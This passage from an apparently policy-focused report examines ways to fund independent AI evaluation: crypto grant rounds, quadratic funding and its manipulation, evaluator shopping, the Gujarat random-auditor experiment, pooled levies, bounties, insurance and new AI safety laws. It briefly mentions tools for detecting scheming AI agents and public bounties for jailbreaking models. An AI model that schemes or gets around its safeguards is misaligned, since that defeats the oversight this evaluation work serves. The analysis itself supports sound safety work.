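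The new tool gave jurors AI-written summaries, which they liked, and an AI model's opinion on each pair of projects. This probably made their answers more consistent, but if jurors tend to accept the model's opinion, traders can make money by predicting the model instead of working out which project is better.

Even with the new tool, only about 20 people completed the whole process in three months. Most of the data came from people the organisers had contacted personally. Niemerg concluded that motivation was the main problem and suggested requiring projects to provide a juror before they could receive money. These jurors would know the software well, but they would also be judging their competitors.

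A committee of three has a great deal of power in a system meant to avoid a central grant committee, because it decides which judgments count. One member also runs the round, and the organisers added their own software to the list of projects eligible for funding. They disclosed both facts and asked for advice on how to design the committee.

### What the money depended on

These programmes have paid for widely used software, often without asking its makers to write long proposals. They have also tested several voting systems with real money and published many of the failures, so their record is unusually useful to anyone who wants to fund evaluation.

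Gitcoin's grant rounds didn't find a lasting source of money. Donors provided only 16% of the combined total of donations and matching funds in Gitcoin Grants 22 (GG22), and 11% in GG24's quadratic rounds. The rest came from the matching pool, which in September 2025 was mostly in ETH, Ethereum's currency (Gitcoin, 2025). When the price of ETH falls, the pool shrinks just as donors who hold cryptocurrency become poorer.

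Gitcoin's own token was a weak reserve. It launched in May 2021, during the boom, and its price has mostly fallen since. The Defiant reported that all the tokens in circulation were worth about $20 million by April 2025. Owocki wrote in 2026 that investors had moved their money to AI and that public goods funding was "on life support".

A few large backers mattered a great deal. Buterin funded the $200,000 prize pool that started Deep Funding, and the Ethereum Foundation helped pay for the jury's new tool. Some programmes also relied on others for money. Pocket Network, for example, gave away $475,000 in tokens, including part of what it had received from Optimism. When a large programme stops, smaller ones that pass on its money may have to stop too.

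Optimism, by contrast, paused while it still had most of its tokens, because it no longer thought that giving them away fitted its strategy. A large reserve therefore isn't enough to protect evaluators if the organisation that holds it can change its mind.

An endowment would be safer. If Gitcoin moved its $10.2 million matching pool into conventional investments and spent 4% a year, it could give away about $408,000 annually. That would pay for ten exercises the size of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, but thorough evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year.

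### Could these programmes pay AI evaluators?

There is little sign that any of them has paid people to test AI systems. Gitcoin has used AI models, but to assess grant applications. It has also become more interested in AI itself. A June update (Gitcoin, 2026) describes concentrated power, collapsing trust and job losses as problems that communities should prepare for, but Gitcoin's new programme pays for "jobs, mutual aid, physical space".

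Conventional funders have done much more. The AI Safety Fund gave over $5 million to 11 grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grantee is building tools to detect scheming by AI agents, and another is automating tests for biological risks. The average grant was about $455,000, almost 100 times the average match in GG24's quadratic rounds. But the Frontier Model Forum is an industry group founded by leading developers, so this money is less independent than a public matching pool would be.

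Quadratic funding could give developers even more influence. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, and each donates $1 to an evaluator known for lenient reports. A stricter evaluator has 500 supporters who give $20 each. If the two evaluators share a $300,000 matching pool under the standard formula, the lenient one gets about $250,000 and the stricter one about $50,000, even though the stricter one raised twice as much in donations.

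| | Lenient evaluator | Strict evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Total donations | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Amount before scaling to the pool | $25 million | $5 million |
| Share of the matching pool | About $250,000 | About $50,000 |

The lenient evaluator raises half as much but gets five times the match. Every donor is a real person, so identity checks wouldn't help. Cluster matching might help if the employees also gave to the same other projects. Organisers could also ban developers' staff from donating, as METR does, but they would then need to know where every donor works.

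Voters would also find AI evaluations harder to judge than software. A programmer can try software to see whether it works, but someone who reads that a model passed a safety test can't easily tell whether the evaluator gave the model enough computing power, or missed a failure that a better tester would have found. Deep Funding's jurors typically spent less than three minutes on each comparison of Ethereum's core projects. kronosapiens found little sign that thinking longer improved their decisions, but those jurors were comparing software that many of them already knew. Checking an AI evaluation properly may require rerunning part of it.

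Some of the most valuable work is confidential. Voters couldn't assess tests of an unreleased model if the evaluator had promised not to discuss them, and would be more likely to reward a dramatic jailbreak that anyone can understand.

Usage figures are a poor measure of an evaluation's value. People might download a benchmark because it is easy to run or makes their model look good. An evaluator who tests carefully for months and finds nothing wrong may attract very little attention, although a hospital could need that result.

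One advantage of retroactive funding for evaluation is that some warnings can be checked later. If an evaluator warns that a model will leak patients' records and it later does, voters can see that the evaluator was right. But if the developer fixes the flaw because of the warning, no leak occurs, and voters would need the developer's records to know what the evaluator had prevented.

The evaluator would also have to cover its costs until the vote. If a test costs $100,000 and has a 50% chance of winning a reward, the reward must be at least $200,000 for the evaluator to break even on average. Established evaluators could borrow or use donations in the meantime, but new ones would struggle. If rewards tended to go to the same applicants again, as Filecoin's do, established evaluators would have a steadier income and be even harder to replace.

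This funding would probably be best used to reward public benchmarks and testing tools that other evaluators already rely on, much as SafeBench's prizes did. Voters could ask government testers and independent laboratories which ones they use. Optimism's fifth round suggests having experts each judge a short list in their own field, and paying enough for the best work that nobody gains by splitting it into pieces. With expert judges and a fund held in dollars, such a programme would closely resemble an ordinary grant-maker, and it would still need someone to refill the fund.

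## Would compulsory fees or insurance work better?

Bounties, prizes and market subsidies usually depend on a sponsor who can stop paying. A law could instead make AI developers pay for evaluation every year. Insurers might also pay, because they lose money when the systems they cover fail. Under either arrangement, someone other than the company being tested could choose the evaluator. Letting companies choose their own evaluators has caused serious trouble in other industries.

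### How companies shop for a good result

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge the safety of the securities they sold. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that if one agency refused to give a top rating, a bank could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on them. When the housing market collapsed, the securities lost much of their value and the agencies sharply downgraded them.

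*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of this conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single rating agency, the team monitoring the ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the rated companies. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

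Shopping for evaluators can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an AI model has a dangerous flaw, and a competent evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it and giving the developer a clean report. If the developer hires five evaluators and publishes only the best result, its chance of having a clean report to publish rises to 67%.

AI developers still have this freedom. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to do this. Such access could be very valuable, but the companies still choose the evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions already exist over what evaluators may publish.

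### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that a different system can work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some didn't take them.

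In 2009, Duflo and colleagues began a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to a new system and left the rest in the old one. In the new system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

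| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Average fee per audit | About $480 | About $900 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop.

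The factories also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports probably changed behaviour mainly at the dirtiest factories because the regulator was much more likely to penalise them. It threatened to close a factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

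Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They tested the whole package at once, so they couldn't tell how much each part contributed. They also warn that the gains might shrink over time if the people repeating the measurements started colluding with the auditors.

Research money funded the central pool, so the experiment didn't test a compulsory fee. Gujarat came closer to one in 2015, when it began assigning auditors randomly across the state. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the experimenters' research network, J-PAL, describes a system in which software picks the auditor and the factory pays a fixed cost. J-PAL doesn't report how accurate audits have been since then.

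AI evaluations would be harder to check. A second inspector can measure the same pollutants at the same pipe ten days later. To repeat an AI evaluation, a second evaluator would need the same model version, surrounding software and access. Gujarat also had legal limits for each pollutant, whereas evaluators often disagree about how to measure a dangerous ability in an AI system.

### A compulsory fund for AI evaluation

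Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled levy, a compulsory fee that goes into a fund for evaluators. Companies that develop AI would pay first, and companies that use it in their own products and services would join later. Fees would depend on the expected work and follow a sliding scale. Evaluators would need a licence for the kind of work they do, so a specialist in classroom software wouldn't automatically be allowed to test a model's hacking ability.

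One body would issue the licences, and a separately governed fund administrator would assign the work. Evaluators would submit plans for each job, and the administrator would rule out any that weren't technically good enough before comparing prices. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement.

Evaluators would be paid in stages, for example after collecting the data, handing over evidence that others could inspect, and submitting the final assessment. To be paid, they would have to use certified staff and follow the agreed plan or justify any changes to it. The administrator wouldn't need to see the findings, which would make it hard to reward favourable ones.

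The proposal draws on two American systems, but neither does quite the same thing.

| System | What the fees pay for | Who chooses the tester |
|---|---|---|
| US audit regulator (the PCAOB) | Oversight of the accountants who audit public companies | The audited company |
| US drug-review fees | Government review of clinical trial results | The drug company arranges its own trials |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Environmental audits | Software, at random |
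| Proposed AI fund | AI evaluations and checks on their quality | The fund administrator |

The American systems show that a government can collect fees from an industry for decades. Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992 and created the audit regulator in 2002. Gujarat is the better precedent for stopping companies from choosing their own testers.

A compulsory fee also deals with free-riding. If the law charged each of the ten organisations in the earlier example $10,000 for their shared test, none could refuse to pay and all ten would be better off. A levy on developers would charge the same users indirectly, since developers would probably pass on some of the cost in their prices.

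The fee could be small. If developers' combined sales were $50 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% of sales would raise $50 million. AISI, the British government's testing body, receives £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. They list levies among several alternatives to the developer-pays model, but don't recommend any of them because there is little evidence about which works best.

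### Should evaluators earn more for finding more failures?

Kalkar and colleagues would ban paying evaluators more for finding more failures, as bounties do, and would also ban paying them for a favourable result.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to test bounties for evaluators. Evaluators first decide whether to invest in careful testing. AI companies then see how good the evaluators are and decide whether to develop AI safely. Over time, evaluators and companies copy whatever strategies earn the most.

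A simplified example shows what goes wrong. Suppose careful testing costs an evaluator $100,000 more than careless testing. A careful evaluator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a careless evaluator has no chance. The government pays $500,000 for each company caught.

| | Company is unsafe | Company is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Careful evaluator's expected profit | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
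| Careless evaluator's profit | $0 | $0 |

If careful testing deters the company from behaving unsafely, the evaluator has nothing to catch, earns no bounty and loses $100,000. The evaluator therefore does better by testing carelessly, and the bounty fails because the company can then get away with behaving unsafely.

A flat fee doesn't solve the problem. If every evaluator receives $200,000, careful ones keep $100,000 and careless ones keep it all. Bova and colleagues recommend paying evaluators unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have found. If the government discovers a share q of those misses, careful testing pays better when:

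$200,000 − $100,000 > (1 − q) × $200,000, so q > 50%

With a fee of $1 million, the government would need to find only 10% of the misses. But Bova and colleagues warn that very generous fees can lead to too much regulation of low-risk AI.

This is a strong argument against paying an assigned evaluator for each failure it finds, but a much weaker one against public bounties for jailbreaks. In the model, a company can choose to be safe, and the evaluator's income then disappears. Real developers work hard on their safeguards and people still find ways around them, so bounty hunters are unlikely to run out of work.

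The model also shows that paying evaluators for completing each stage isn't enough without checks on quality. Kalkar and colleagues propose that reviewers check randomly chosen evaluations as well as the most important ones. Where feasible, testers would also slip simulated cases into an evaluator's routine work. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated problems would get no new assignments. With these penalties, the proposal is much closer than a simple flat fee to what Bova and colleagues recommend.

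The Gujarat experiment suggests also paying auditors for accuracy. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, after falling throughout the first year. Duflo and colleagues didn't randomise the bonus separately, so something else might have caused the jump, but the timing is persuasive. Auditors gained nothing by inventing violations, because the bonus depended on matching a second measurement.

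### Insurers as buyers of evaluation

An insurer has a financial reason to want accurate evaluations. Suppose it sells policies that each pay $10 million if an AI system causes a serious loss. It thinks the chance is 2% a year, so it expects to pay out $200,000 a year per policy. If the real chance is 4%, it will pay out an extra $200,000 per policy on average, or $10 million a year on 50 policies. If it overestimates the risk, a better-informed rival can offer lower prices and take its customers.

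Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services" for this reason. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the idea. An insurer can also spread the cost of testing. If 200 of its customers use the same model, a $100,000 test costs $500 per customer.

But the insurer would have little reason to publish the results, because its rivals could use them for free. Its customers might get better prices and advice, but a hospital insured elsewhere wouldn't see the results.

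Munich Re and start-ups including Armilla, Corgi and Embroker already sell separate AI liability policies that cover between $2 million and $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Some insurers already consider a company's AI practices when deciding whether to cover it, though IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes these as early signs.

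Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some policies explicitly cover AI losses and others exclude them, while many older policies were written without AI in mind and leave coverage unclear. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Underwriting Brake* (2026), the study found that insurers specialise, with Munich Re focusing on models whose performance gets worse over time, and Armilla and the Lloyd's market covering false statements by AI.

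Large insurers are meanwhile excluding AI from their standard policies. LaPorte (2026) reports in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among those with approval. These exclusions could push customers towards specialist policies, whose sellers have more reason to test AI systems, or leave them without cover.

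The worst losses are the hardest to insure. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once (AI Central's *The coverage gap*). If an insurer has 1,000 policies of $2 million each and 1% of customers claim the full amount in a typical year, it pays out $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for all of them, the insurer owes $2 billion.

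Insurers cap their payouts, which limits their incentive to prevent a catastrophe. An insurer with a $50 million policy bears at most 5% of a $1 billion loss. It might sensibly pay for tests of everyday mistakes but not for tests of the risk of a biological attack.

Developers themselves have trouble getting enough insurance. OpenAI couldn't buy as much as it might need for potential lawsuits, according to a 2025 report cited by EconoFact. The company has considered setting up its own insurance subsidiary (The Stack's *You've put AI everywhere, but can you insure against AI going wrong?*). If that subsidiary hired evaluators, OpenAI would still be choosing and paying them.

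Insurers also need better evaluations before they can price AI risks well. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that current methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose", as quoted in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Benchmarks measure performance in controlled tests, but insurers need to know how often a system will cause losses in use. Insurance could become an important source of funding for evaluation, but others will probably have to pay for much of the early research.

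### What the law already requires

Illinois has created the clearest legal demand for independent audits. A law signed in July 2026 requires large AI developers to have one every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

Under the Illinois law, the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither may have a financial interest in the other and that payment can't depend on the results. These protections help, but an auditor that writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient. In 2008 they agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront. That made it harder for a bank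 to withhold the fee after a bad rating, but the bank could still choose another agency next time.

The audit also covers less than a full safety evaluation. Auditors check whether the developer has followed the law and whether its internal controls work, but they don't have to test the model for dangerous abilities. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If a thorough audit costs several million dollars, paying the penalty could be cheaper, although the damage to the company's reputation would probably cost more.

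| Place | What the law does | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Requires annual audits of large developers from 2028 | The developer |
| California | Licenses independent evaluators but doesn't require anyone to use them | Whoever hires one |
| Connecticut | Sets up a trial with up to five evaluators | The state selects the evaluators |
| New York | Charges large developers for the cost of a regulator's office | No audit required |

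Illinois also charges large developers for the cost of running its law. New York and Illinois have both accepted compulsory fees for AI oversight, but the fees fund the regulators, not evaluators. New York's lawmakers dropped an audit requirement that was in an early version of their bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

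The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also creates some demand. Developers that sign it must undergo independent external evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can more easily show that they comply with EU law. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and Chinese developers hadn't signed.

The US FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to have licensed evaluators assess them every six months. Congress hasn't passed it.

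### Capture, delay and the cost to small developers

The companies that pay into a fund may try to control it. If three developers provided most of the money, their threat to challenge the fees in court could make the administrator cautious. Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies and evaluators out of the fund's management, collect fees in advance and hold a reserve. A public body would approve the budget, and outside accountants would publish a yearly audit.

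These rules would make capture harder, but a single fund is a tempting target for politicians. A government that disliked a certain kind of research could stop the fund from paying for it, and every evaluator that depended on the fund would suffer. Philanthropic money would still be valuable for questions the fund's managers preferred to avoid.

A compulsory system could also be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If the fund took three months to compare plans and appoint an evaluator, the evaluator would often start work on an outdated model. The administrator could instead assign an evaluator to each developer in advance. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about a company. Gujarat's original rules let an audit firm work for the same factory for at most three years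 in a row, which seems a reasonable compromise between giving auditors time to learn about a factory and preventing them from becoming too close to it.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a start-up without the capacity for even a basic audit might decide not to launch its product. For a company with $5 million in sales, a flat fee of $1 million would take a fifth of revenue, whereas a 0.1% levy on sales would take $5,000. The fund could use larger companies' money to test the start-up's model if it seemed dangerous. The start-up's staff would still have to spend time on the audit, so regulators would need a quick way to exempt low-risk products.

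A levy on sales raises nothing from a developer that gives its model away, and a state may struggle to collect from a foreign company. But a fund could still use other developers' payments to test models that anyone can download.

### Spending a levy on bounties, prizes and markets

A levy could also pay for the market mechanisms described earlier. Kalkar and colleagues don't propose this, but their fund would set aside money for retesting and for developing new methods, and bounties and prizes could serve both purposes. A $50 million annual budget might look like this:

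| Use | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| 30 assigned evaluations at $1 million each | $30 million |
| Full repeats of six of them | $6 million |
| Bounties for flaws that evaluators missed | $7 million |
| Prizes for new tests | $2 million |
| Prediction market subsidies | $1 million |
| Administration and reserve | $4 million |

The bounties would help the fund discover careless evaluations. Seven million dollars would cover about 97 valid findings, if each flaw earned a $50,000 bounty and took $22,000 to check, the lower of the earlier estimates for specialist grading. An evaluator would lose part of its fee if it missed a flaw that its agreed plan should have caught. This penalty would need to be well above $50,000, so that an evaluator couldn't profit by leaving a flaw for a friend to report. It shouldn't apply to every new jailbreak, because even a careful evaluator will miss some.

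The prize money would pay for eight contests the size of SafeBench, which gave out $250,000. The fund could announce them every year to give people a reason to replace tests as they become outdated. Licensed evaluators could enter but shouldn't help judge the entries.

Prediction markets would benefit most from compulsory evaluation. The $1 million would cover the larger subsidy in the earlier example of 100 models, and the fund would already be paying for the tests that settle the bets. A developer that expected a bad result couldn't refuse to take part. The fund would have to ban its own staff and evaluators from trading.

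The fund would also have to randomly choose the tests that settle the market. If traders became worried about a model, the fund could use its reserve to investigate it immediately, but should keep that result out of the random draw to avoid distorting prices.
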